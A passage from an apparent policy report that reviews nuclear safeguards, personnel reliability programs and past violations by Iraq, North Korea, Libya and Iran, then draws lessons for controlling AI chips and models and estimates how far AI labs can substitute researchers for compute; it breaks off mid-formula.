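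The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, evaluates people with access to nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons material. Each year they need a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. They also face random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor with reasonable doubts about someone must remove that person from the work immediately, and others decide the case afterward.

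According to figures compiled by the physician Herbert Abrams, the Defense Department removed roughly 3% to 5% of its certified personnel each year between 1975 and 1990. That is 3,000 to 5,000 a year out of 100,000 people who had passed the entry checks. Probably few of them were would-be thieves or saboteurs, since the reasons for removal included alcohol, drugs and negligence. Still, the removals are a strong reason to keep evaluating people after they are hired, because people change and entry checks miss problems.

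The two-person rule limits what any remaining bad insider can do. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If one person in a thousand were willing to misuse a weapon, and each person's willingness were independent of the other's, both members of a pair would be willing only one time in a million. People who train and work together often aren't independent in this way.

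Cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana showed how widely misconduct can spread among colleagues. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers there had shared answers to their proficiency tests, and by the end of the month it had implicated 92 of about 190, including some who knew and said nothing. Two officers picked at random had nearly a one-in-four chance of both being implicated. Sharing test answers is much less serious than misusing a missile, but the program relies on colleagues to report each other, and here they mostly hadn't. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use.

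In a worse case earlier, in August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota who meant to load a B-52 bomber with unarmed cruise missiles mistakenly took six with nuclear warheads. The crews that fetched the missiles from storage, towed them to the aircraft and loaded them should each have checked them, as should the bomber's own crew. None did so properly, and the bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. For about 36 hours nobody knew that the warheads were missing from storage.

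The Air Force blamed a general decline in discipline in handling weapons. This decline was a latent condition in Reason's sense, and it had left a gap in every check at once. More vetting could not have helped much, because reliability screening looks for people who are unstable, impaired or disloyal, and it had approved these airmen. Afterward, 65 of them lost their certification.

### How the layers feed one another

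Each layer also produces information that the others can use. Under the Additional Protocol, exporting states report every shipment of listed nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm it. If a state buys parts for an enrichment plant but has declared no such plant, the agency can ask for an explanation and then request access to the place where the parts were supposed to go. The agency could not have identified that place from the importing state's accounts alone.

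States send these reports quarterly, within 60 days of the end of the quarter, so five months may pass before the agency learns of a shipment made on the first day of a quarter. The reports also include only sales that went ahead. A refused sale may be more revealing, because it often means that a supplier distrusted the buyer, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to report it. The agency has to rely on governments and companies to volunteer that information.

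Suppliers notify each other when they deny an export, which stops a buyer from simply trying the next country. A version of the NSG guidelines published by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) calls for particular caution toward a state whose companies have been denied exports by more than one government. It also says suppliers should not authorize transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state that an IAEA report before the agency's Board of Governors has identified as in breach of its safeguards agreement.

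The link from inspectors to suppliers is limited. The IAEA doesn't belong to the NSG or take part in its work, and the model safeguards agreement forbids the agency to pass on what its inspectors learn, except for specific information that the board needs. States might not let inspectors in without this confidentiality, but it means that suppliers may hear of a problem only once it is serious enough to go to the board.

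IAEA analysts combine much of this in acquisition path analysis. For each state with a comprehensive agreement, they list the plausible ways to obtain one significant quantity. One path might be to divert declared spent fuel, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. A state must complete every step in a path but needs only one path, so the agency can concentrate on the steps and paths that matter most in that state. The analysts deliberately do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them.

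### The regime in 2026

Safeguards now reach almost every country. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), all but three of the NPT members without nuclear weapons had a safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements into force, which leaves only Equatorial Guinea without one. The Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, and another 12 had signed it. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

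Nuclear safeguards cover more on paper than inspectors can confirm. According to the European Union's statement, 75 states have a "broader conclusion", which is the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency is still evaluating 63 other states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. War has kept inspectors from verifying some of Ukraine's declared material.

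Iran is the most serious case. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors noted that inspectors had been unable to verify the country's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, though the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. Iran had told the IAEA in February that, after the attacks on its territory, normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Supplier controls can continue without inspections or Iran's consent, but they can't affect uranium that Iran has already enriched.

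## How nuclear violations were caught, and what carries over to AI

States that cheat on nuclear safeguards have mostly avoided the material that inspectors watch. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Those that cheated built secret plants or made false declarations about their past activities. The main cases differ in who discovered the cheating and how long it took.

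### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972. In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium, first with large electromagnets and later also with centrifuges. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where inspectors checked reactor fuel about twice a year. They did not go into the neighboring buildings, and as late as November 1990 they found all the declared fuel in place.

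Export controls missed the program too. Iraq bought dual-use goods that suppliers did not yet control, and German specialists sold it centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company.

Iraq hid the program for about nine years, until its defeat in the Gulf War exposed it. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go almost anywhere, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about the electromagnets. That June, inspectors photographed trucks removing the equipment from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. After a second defection in 1995, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also planned to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb from it before inspectors noticed. The war stopped that plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the discovery of the program prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to widen its controls.

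### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

Routine safeguards worked best in North Korea. It joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. This meant that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples couldn't show how much more.

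The inspectors had needed only months to find inconsistencies in North Korea's plutonium declaration, but they now depended on American intelligence to learn how much plutonium it had made. Satellite pictures showed two suspected waste sites that might reveal the total. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants for eight years, then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

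### Khan, Libya and the *BBC China*

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam from 1972 for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he translated German centrifuge designs at the enrichment plant in Almelo. A colleague grew suspicious, and in 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. Khan left for Pakistan that December with designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

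Pakistan was outside the NPT, so its enrichment plant broke no safeguards agreement. By the time Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Khan was also selling centrifuge technology to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's suppliers included the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who provided centrifuge components for decades, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

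Libya, an NPT member, began buying from the network in the 1990s and eventually ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. Many were made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and shipped through Dubai. Safeguards inspectors didn't notice, but American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programs. It had been talking to the British and American governments since March, so the seizure may only have hastened the decision.

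### Iran from Natanz to 2026

Iran began centrifuge research in 1985 and bought drawings from Khan's network two years later. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly named Natanz, where Iran was building a large enrichment plant. Baker finds it convincing that US intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site.

Iran's arrangements with the agency required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. But Iran had secretly imported uranium in 1991 and used some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium there in 2003, and Iran admitted the tests. In 2009, Iran declared a second hidden plant, Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence services knew about the plant.

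Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have lost track even of declared material. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, but its fuel is Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%.

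Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran says talks on inspections can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's November board meeting. Washington has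 offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program.

| Case | What was hidden | What missed it | What caught it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment by electromagnet and centrifuge | Safeguards, export controls | Postwar inspections, defectors | About nine years |
| North Korea | Extra plutonium | No safeguards in force until 1992 | Routine samples; satellites for the waste sites | About three years, but months once inspections began |
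| Khan in the Netherlands | Copying of centrifuge designs | Vetting and workplace security | A colleague, but nobody stopped Khan | About a year |
| Libya and Khan's network | Purchase of a centrifuge plant | Safeguards, export controls | Intelligence services | About six years for Libya's purchases |
| Iran, 1985–2002 | Enrichment program and uranium imports | Safeguards, export controls | Intelligence and an opposition group; samples confirmed it | About 17 years |
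| Iran since June 2025 | Location and state of enriched uranium; the Isfahan plant | Inspectors have no access | Unresolved | 17 months by November 2026 |

### Who did the catching

Routine safeguards made the first discovery in only one of these cases, North Korea. Baker gets a similar result by counting secret facilities. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four states: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, where Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 before the agency knew of it. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had granted after the war. The agency's ordinary procedures did not start any of the four investigations. (North Korea counts as a tip here because the samples exposed a false declaration, while American intelligence pointed to the sites.)

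Intelligence alone is not enough to catch violations. Safeguards are probably why cheats built secret plants, which cost more and take longer than stealing material from a declared one. Inspectors also provide evidence that other governments will believe. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British officials said that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Inspectors reported no sign of this, and searches after the invasion proved them right. In Iran today, the agency at least knows from the old accounts roughly how much uranium it has to look for.

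The cases also come almost entirely from states without an Additional Protocol in force. No state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant with the protocol in force, which may mean that the protocol deters cheating or that any such attempts haven't been discovered. The times in the table could be too short on average, because programs that stay hidden aren't included.

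Khan is close to an example of one person whose know-how defeated controls on nuclear material. His designs and contacts gave Pakistan a route to highly enriched uranium and later helped three more countries. But Pakistan also needed an organization of engineers to use the designs, and parts from European firms, which it could often buy because export lists covered whole centrifuges but not their components. Libya got designs, thousands of parts and drawings of a bomb, but never had a working enrichment plant.

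### Do supply controls work?

Physicist R. Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks Khan mattered less than people suppose. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can build basic centrifuges of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to a passage quoted in Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. It would also be very hard to detect.

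Kemp bases this on the histories of about 20 national centrifuge programs. Fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Much of the know-how was available early. In 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe wrote a report at the University of Virginia on a simple centrifuge developed in the Soviet Union. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior American officials tried that year to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. Their effort came too late to contain Zippe's report. The head of Iraq's centrifuge program later said he had got a copy from an Italian on the original mailing list.

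Even then, secrecy could at best delay other countries. In 1964 Union Carbide, a US government contractor, estimated that one group of countries would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if they had some technical knowledge of American work. By these figures, also from the National Security Archive, keeping that knowledge secret would delay them by three years.

At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright presented research on how much past nuclear weapons programs relied on foreign governments, firms and smugglers. *Preventing Illegal Exports* finds that enrichment has generally needed more foreign help than plutonium separation, and that how much help a state got depended partly on how effective export controls were.

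The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete for customers, and spread more slowly when great powers restrain them. Seven states got the bomb between 1945 and 1974. Two more did from 1975 to 1990, after suppliers had begun to coordinate. One more did by 2014, while South Africa gave up its weapons.

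That count fits Gheorghe's theory, but a fall in demand could also explain it. The NPT and American alliances gave many states reasons not to want a bomb, and Kemp points out that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges without going on to build one. The threat of sanctions may have discouraged others. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have a poor record because the states most afraid of them never start a weapons program, leaving only isolated regimes to punish.

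Kemp's evidence also has a gap. It shows that many countries could build centrifuges alone, but Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya, which wanted them for weapons, all turned to foreign suppliers. They presumably expected this to be quicker or safer, but it exposed them to controls and spies, as the *BBC China* case shows. Kemp also concedes, in MIT News' *3 Questions*, that a state still has to know how to run a research program. Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse.

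Iran shows how hard it is to measure how much export controls delay a nuclear program. Nineteen years passed between its purchase of Khan's drawings and its first enrichment at Natanz in 2006. Export controls forced it to use middlemen and accept poor parts, but bad management and a diplomatic pause also slowed it down. The controls also had gaps. NTI's *New article and story map detail state-sponsored nuclear dual-use trafficking* describes how pressure transducers, which US rules strictly regulate, traveled from Massachusetts to Natanz. The record supports the claim that supply controls slowed some weak or isolated programs, though nobody has established by how much. It doesn't show that they can stop a competent state that is willing to wait.

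### What carries over to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison is partly apt, since both are physical, expensive to make and necessary for the finished product. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because very few firms make advanced ones, while uranium mines and processing plants, as Baker notes, are spread across many countries.

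Inspectors can count chips, as they do fuel assemblies, so a thief can't conceal a theft within measurement error. But the number of chips makes them hard to track. If manufacturers shipped five million AI chips in a year and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 50,000 would be enough for a large training run. Ansari points out that chips are not radioactive, so a detector at the border can't find them. They also don't leave anything like the uranium traces that exposed Iran's violations.

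A bomb uses up its uranium, whereas a chip can train one model after another. But uranium keeps almost indefinitely, while chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A state can therefore stop once it has hidden enough uranium for ten bombs, but a developer who wants to stay near the frontier must keep smuggling chips, which gives investigators more chances to catch the network.

Remote access has no nuclear equivalent. A company can train a model on chips that never leave a foreign data center, but nobody can make a bomb with uranium that stays in another country's vault. Even a complete inventory of chips would not reveal who was using them or for what. Nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a piece of hardware was computing. They also rely on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military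 AI Risks* (2026), nothing comparable can yet reveal that an AI system will cause harm before it does.

The comparison is weakest for model weights. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and reports that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Khan's drawings come closest, but Pakistan needed years of work, imported parts and uranium to use them, while a thief who copies weights gets a finished product. Libya's incompetence kept it from using what it had bought. Incompetence would be much less of an obstacle to using stolen weights, because running a model takes far less skill than training one. A vetting lapse like the one in Amsterdam could therefore do more damage at an AI company, and much sooner.

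The nuclear experience with know-how carries over best to AI, and it suggests that know-how is hard to contain. Centrifuge designs spread through an ordinary mailing list before anyone restricted them, and AI researchers have published far more. Secrecy from the start might not help much either. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that the key ideas of an equally secure AI project would also leak. A rival who learned those ideas would still need chips to train a model, much as a bomb maker needs scarce material.

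*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It finds that effective controls mostly focus on physical assets. The nuclear model may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. That description fits training a frontier model well, but not running published weights on a small cluster.

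Baker also limits the comparison to training on large numbers of specialized chips, and is fairly hopeful about that case. Governments would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and set up a modest inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker argues that the remaining obstacles would then be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

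It is uncertain whether governments would accept strict inspections early enough. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Baker's history shows that the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, and that it took Iraq's near success in building a bomb to bring about the biggest improvement in safeguards. By then, Iraq had been hiding its program for nine years and still had no bomb. At the pace of 2010 to 2023, the computation used for notable AI models would double 18 times in nine years.

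## How far one AI input can replace another

An AI developer without enough chips may be able to compensate by hiring people who get more out of the chips it has, whereas a bomb maker without uranium or plutonium can't compensate by hiring more engineers. How well this substitution works for AI affects whether a government needs to control both chips and personnel.

### Substitutes and complements

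Two inputs are substitutes if more of one easily makes up for less of the other, and complements if it doesn't. Oil and gas are substitutes in a power plant that can burn either. Buses and drivers are complements, since a company with ten buses gets little from an eleventh driver.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute (computing power), a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions.

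The standard formula with a constant σ gives output *Y* from compute *C* and research effort *L*:

Y = [a·C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and its limit is Y = C^a · L^(1−a).

With equal weights (*a* = ½) and both inputs starting at 1, output is also 1. Suppose a chip control then halves compute, and the lab hires researchers until output is back to 1.

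- If σ is 2, the exponents inside the bracket are ½, so the lab needs ½√0.5 + ½√L = 1. This gives an *L* of about 1.67.
- If σ is 1, it needs √(0.5 × L) = 1, so research effort has to double.
- If σ is 0.5, the exponents are −1, and it needs 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/L = 1. The first term is already 1, so no finite *L* is enough. Doubling research effort brings output back to 0.8, and ten times the effort brings it to 0.95.

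The size of the cut matters as much as σ:

| Compute left | Research effort needed if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.67 | 2 | No finite amount |
| A tenth | 2.84 | 10 | No finite amount; output can't pass 0.2 |

A lab can hire its way out of a mild shortage in all three cases. Under a severe one, the cases have almost nothing in common. (The formula shouldn't be pushed too far. With σ at 2, four times the research effort would restore output with no chips at all, which is absurd.)

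If σ is 2, a chip control alone achieves little against a lab that can hire freely, and a second control, on personnel, keeps the lab from replacing chips with researchers. If σ is 0.5, the chip control is mostly effective alone, and a personnel control mainly guards against its failure. If σ is 1, the lab can always recover in principle, but it may not find the ten times as many researchers it would need, so the shortage of experts has some of the effect of a personnel control without any rule.

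A government that doesn't know σ has another reason to control both compute and research effort. If it halves compute and holds research effort at 1, output falls to 0.73, 0.71 or 0.67 in the three cases. These results are close because σ affects output mostly through hiring, which the second control prevents.

### Estimates for compute and research labor

Nobody has measured σ for labs under chip controls. Whitfill and Wu (2025) came closest in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but they were studying whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips or would run out of compute to test their ideas.

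They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of headcount, pay, research compute and the rental price of chips. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of people and compute, then looked at how the mix changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With that σ, a lab that lost half its compute in the example above would need only about 62% more research effort.

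Because bigger models need bigger experiments, Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

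Both results come from the same history. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply relative to pay, and labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which is consistent with compute being able to replace people. But models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Labs still spent more on experiments, as would be expected if the experiments were essential.

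The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio, a third of training compute, for every lab and year. That assumption holds the number of experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how labs vary it. The first version is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. DeepSeek, the only one of the four labs that US chip controls target, has only two years of data, and its rental prices don't reflect what it would have paid for chips it wasn't allowed to buy.

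Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They would like labs to give teams random amounts of staff and compute, but acknowledge that this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise, because in the equal-weights example doubling research effort raises output by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better, because output then rises 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5.

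Other figures are assumptions or guesses. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a σ of 1 between compute and scientists. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth, and such models draw on how machines and workers replace each other across the economy. Tadepalli also counts only the chips that run automated researchers as compute, so the figure does not account for a shortage of chips for experiments or training.

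Two more values of σ come from a disagreement about how much more productive Anthropic's staff would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain among employees using its Mythos model, and estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times that gain, or fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is skeptical, and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. With equal weights and fixed compute, the fortyfold estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.51 and the fivefold guess to about 0.75.

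| Basis | σ | Research effort needed to make up for losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 1.6 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with other prices | 0.89 | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| Tadepalli's assumption | 0.61 | 3.6 times |
| Anthropic's fortyfold estimate | 0.51 | 20 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | No finite amount |

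Most of these values are below 1, which favors chip controls. But only Whitfill and Wu estimated theirs from data on AI labs, and their results lie at both ends of the table.

### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Extra researchers make up for missing chips mainly by finding better algorithms. One well-known estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. If a lab could count on that pace, eight months of progress would make up for losing half its chips.

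Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, though the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain came to less than 100-fold.

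They then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the missing gain depends on scale. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at large scale, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Efficiency rises 3,360-fold in the full reconstruction, and these two changes account for 88% of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

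Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The study also stops in that year and omits later methods such as training models to reason at length. But when they varied the measured trend by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

A lab with few chips also uses Transformers, so with a tenth of the leader's compute it gets what a Transformer delivers at that scale, with no further penalty for lower efficiency. But the finding does undermine the hope that a lab can keep its compute fixed while its algorithms improve at the historical pace. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Gundlach's group estimates that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training is 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that loses half its compute would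 make up for the loss in nine months at the first rate and 20 months at the second. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook an invention that helps only at large scale if they can't test it at that scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were expanding and looked for them. If so, a lab whose compute stopped growing might look for other kinds of algorithms and find more than past progress suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways to do this, including better predictions from small experiments and approaches that need less compute. It also warns that efficiency and compute grew together for so long that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Chinese labs are the closest thing to a test of those separate effects.

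### What Chinese labs did about the shortage

People often cite DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, as proof that a lab can manage without the best chips. DeepSeek says the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the first US limits. It matches the H100 at arithmetic but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed.

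Some of V3's engineering was clearly a response to those limits. DeepSeek's programmers set aside part of every chip to manage communication with the other chips, which hid much of the delay from the slow links. A lab with H100s had less reason to do this.

Much of the rest of V3's design would have made sense even for labs with plenty of chips, because chips cost money. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. Google's researchers had published such models years before the chip controls, and Gundlach and colleagues credit the design with roughly a twofold saving. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's H100 supported for all customers.

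A fair test would compare Chinese labs with unrestricted ones over the same years. If efficiency everywhere improves about threefold a year, a Chinese lab that matches a year-old American model with a third of the compute has only kept pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. This is the right comparison, although Amodei favors export controls and runs a competitor. A lab can also look more efficient than it is if it trained on a stronger model's outputs or rented chips abroad.

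The V3 figure also leaves out a lot of compute. DeepSeek said that it covered only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. If V3 fits that pattern, the earlier work took around 25 million more chip-hours. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore constrain developers much more than the published figure implies.

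Of the responses to scarcity, switching to Chinese chips is most clearly a result of it, although Beijing's pressure to buy domestic products also plays a part. Labs had years of software written for Nvidia's chips and little other reason to rewrite it for Huawei's. The change has been easier for running models than for training them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference. Domestic chips replace one kind of compute with another, so they are a gap in the chip controls themselves, which controls on people or data would close only indirectly.

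Labs can also shift compute from training to inference. A smaller model can match a larger one on some problems if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 with enough extra work at inference. Whether this saves chips overall depends on how much the model is used. If each answer takes an extra 2 × 10^16 operations, the saving in training is used up after about five billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number in days, but a lab that keeps the model for its own research would take far longer.

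OpenAI, which faced no chip controls, released the first widely used reasoning model in September 2024, so scarcity didn't cause this shift. But the shift did suit Chinese labs. Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance but faster memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce text. As Ansari points out, legal thresholds that count only training operations miss capability gained at inference.

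### When compute does the researchers' work

The estimates above mostly treat research effort as something people supply, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli describes how the company catalogued 378 kinds of research task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks they cover.

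Whitfill and Wu's model shows what happens to the personnel lever if an AI can do a researcher's whole job. Research effort becomes

L = H + A·K/c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K* is the compute for running AI researchers, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the outset. Suppose a lab has 1,000 people and enough compute to run the equivalent of 3,000 more. If it loses half its people, research effort falls by an eighth. If it loses half its compute, research effort falls by three eighths, and it can also run only half as many experiments. Controls on people have lost much of their force, and controls on chips have gained it.

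Labs are already using chips this way. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The Decoder describes a more extreme scenario from Anthropic, in which AI systems are fully self-improving and only compute limits the pace. Hiring restrictions would have no effect in that scenario.

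Skeptics reply that AI does the routine work while the scarce part, judgment about what is worth trying, still belongs to a few people. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual economic formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, α, from tasks that only humans can do. However many AI researchers a lab runs, its research output can't exceed

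L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

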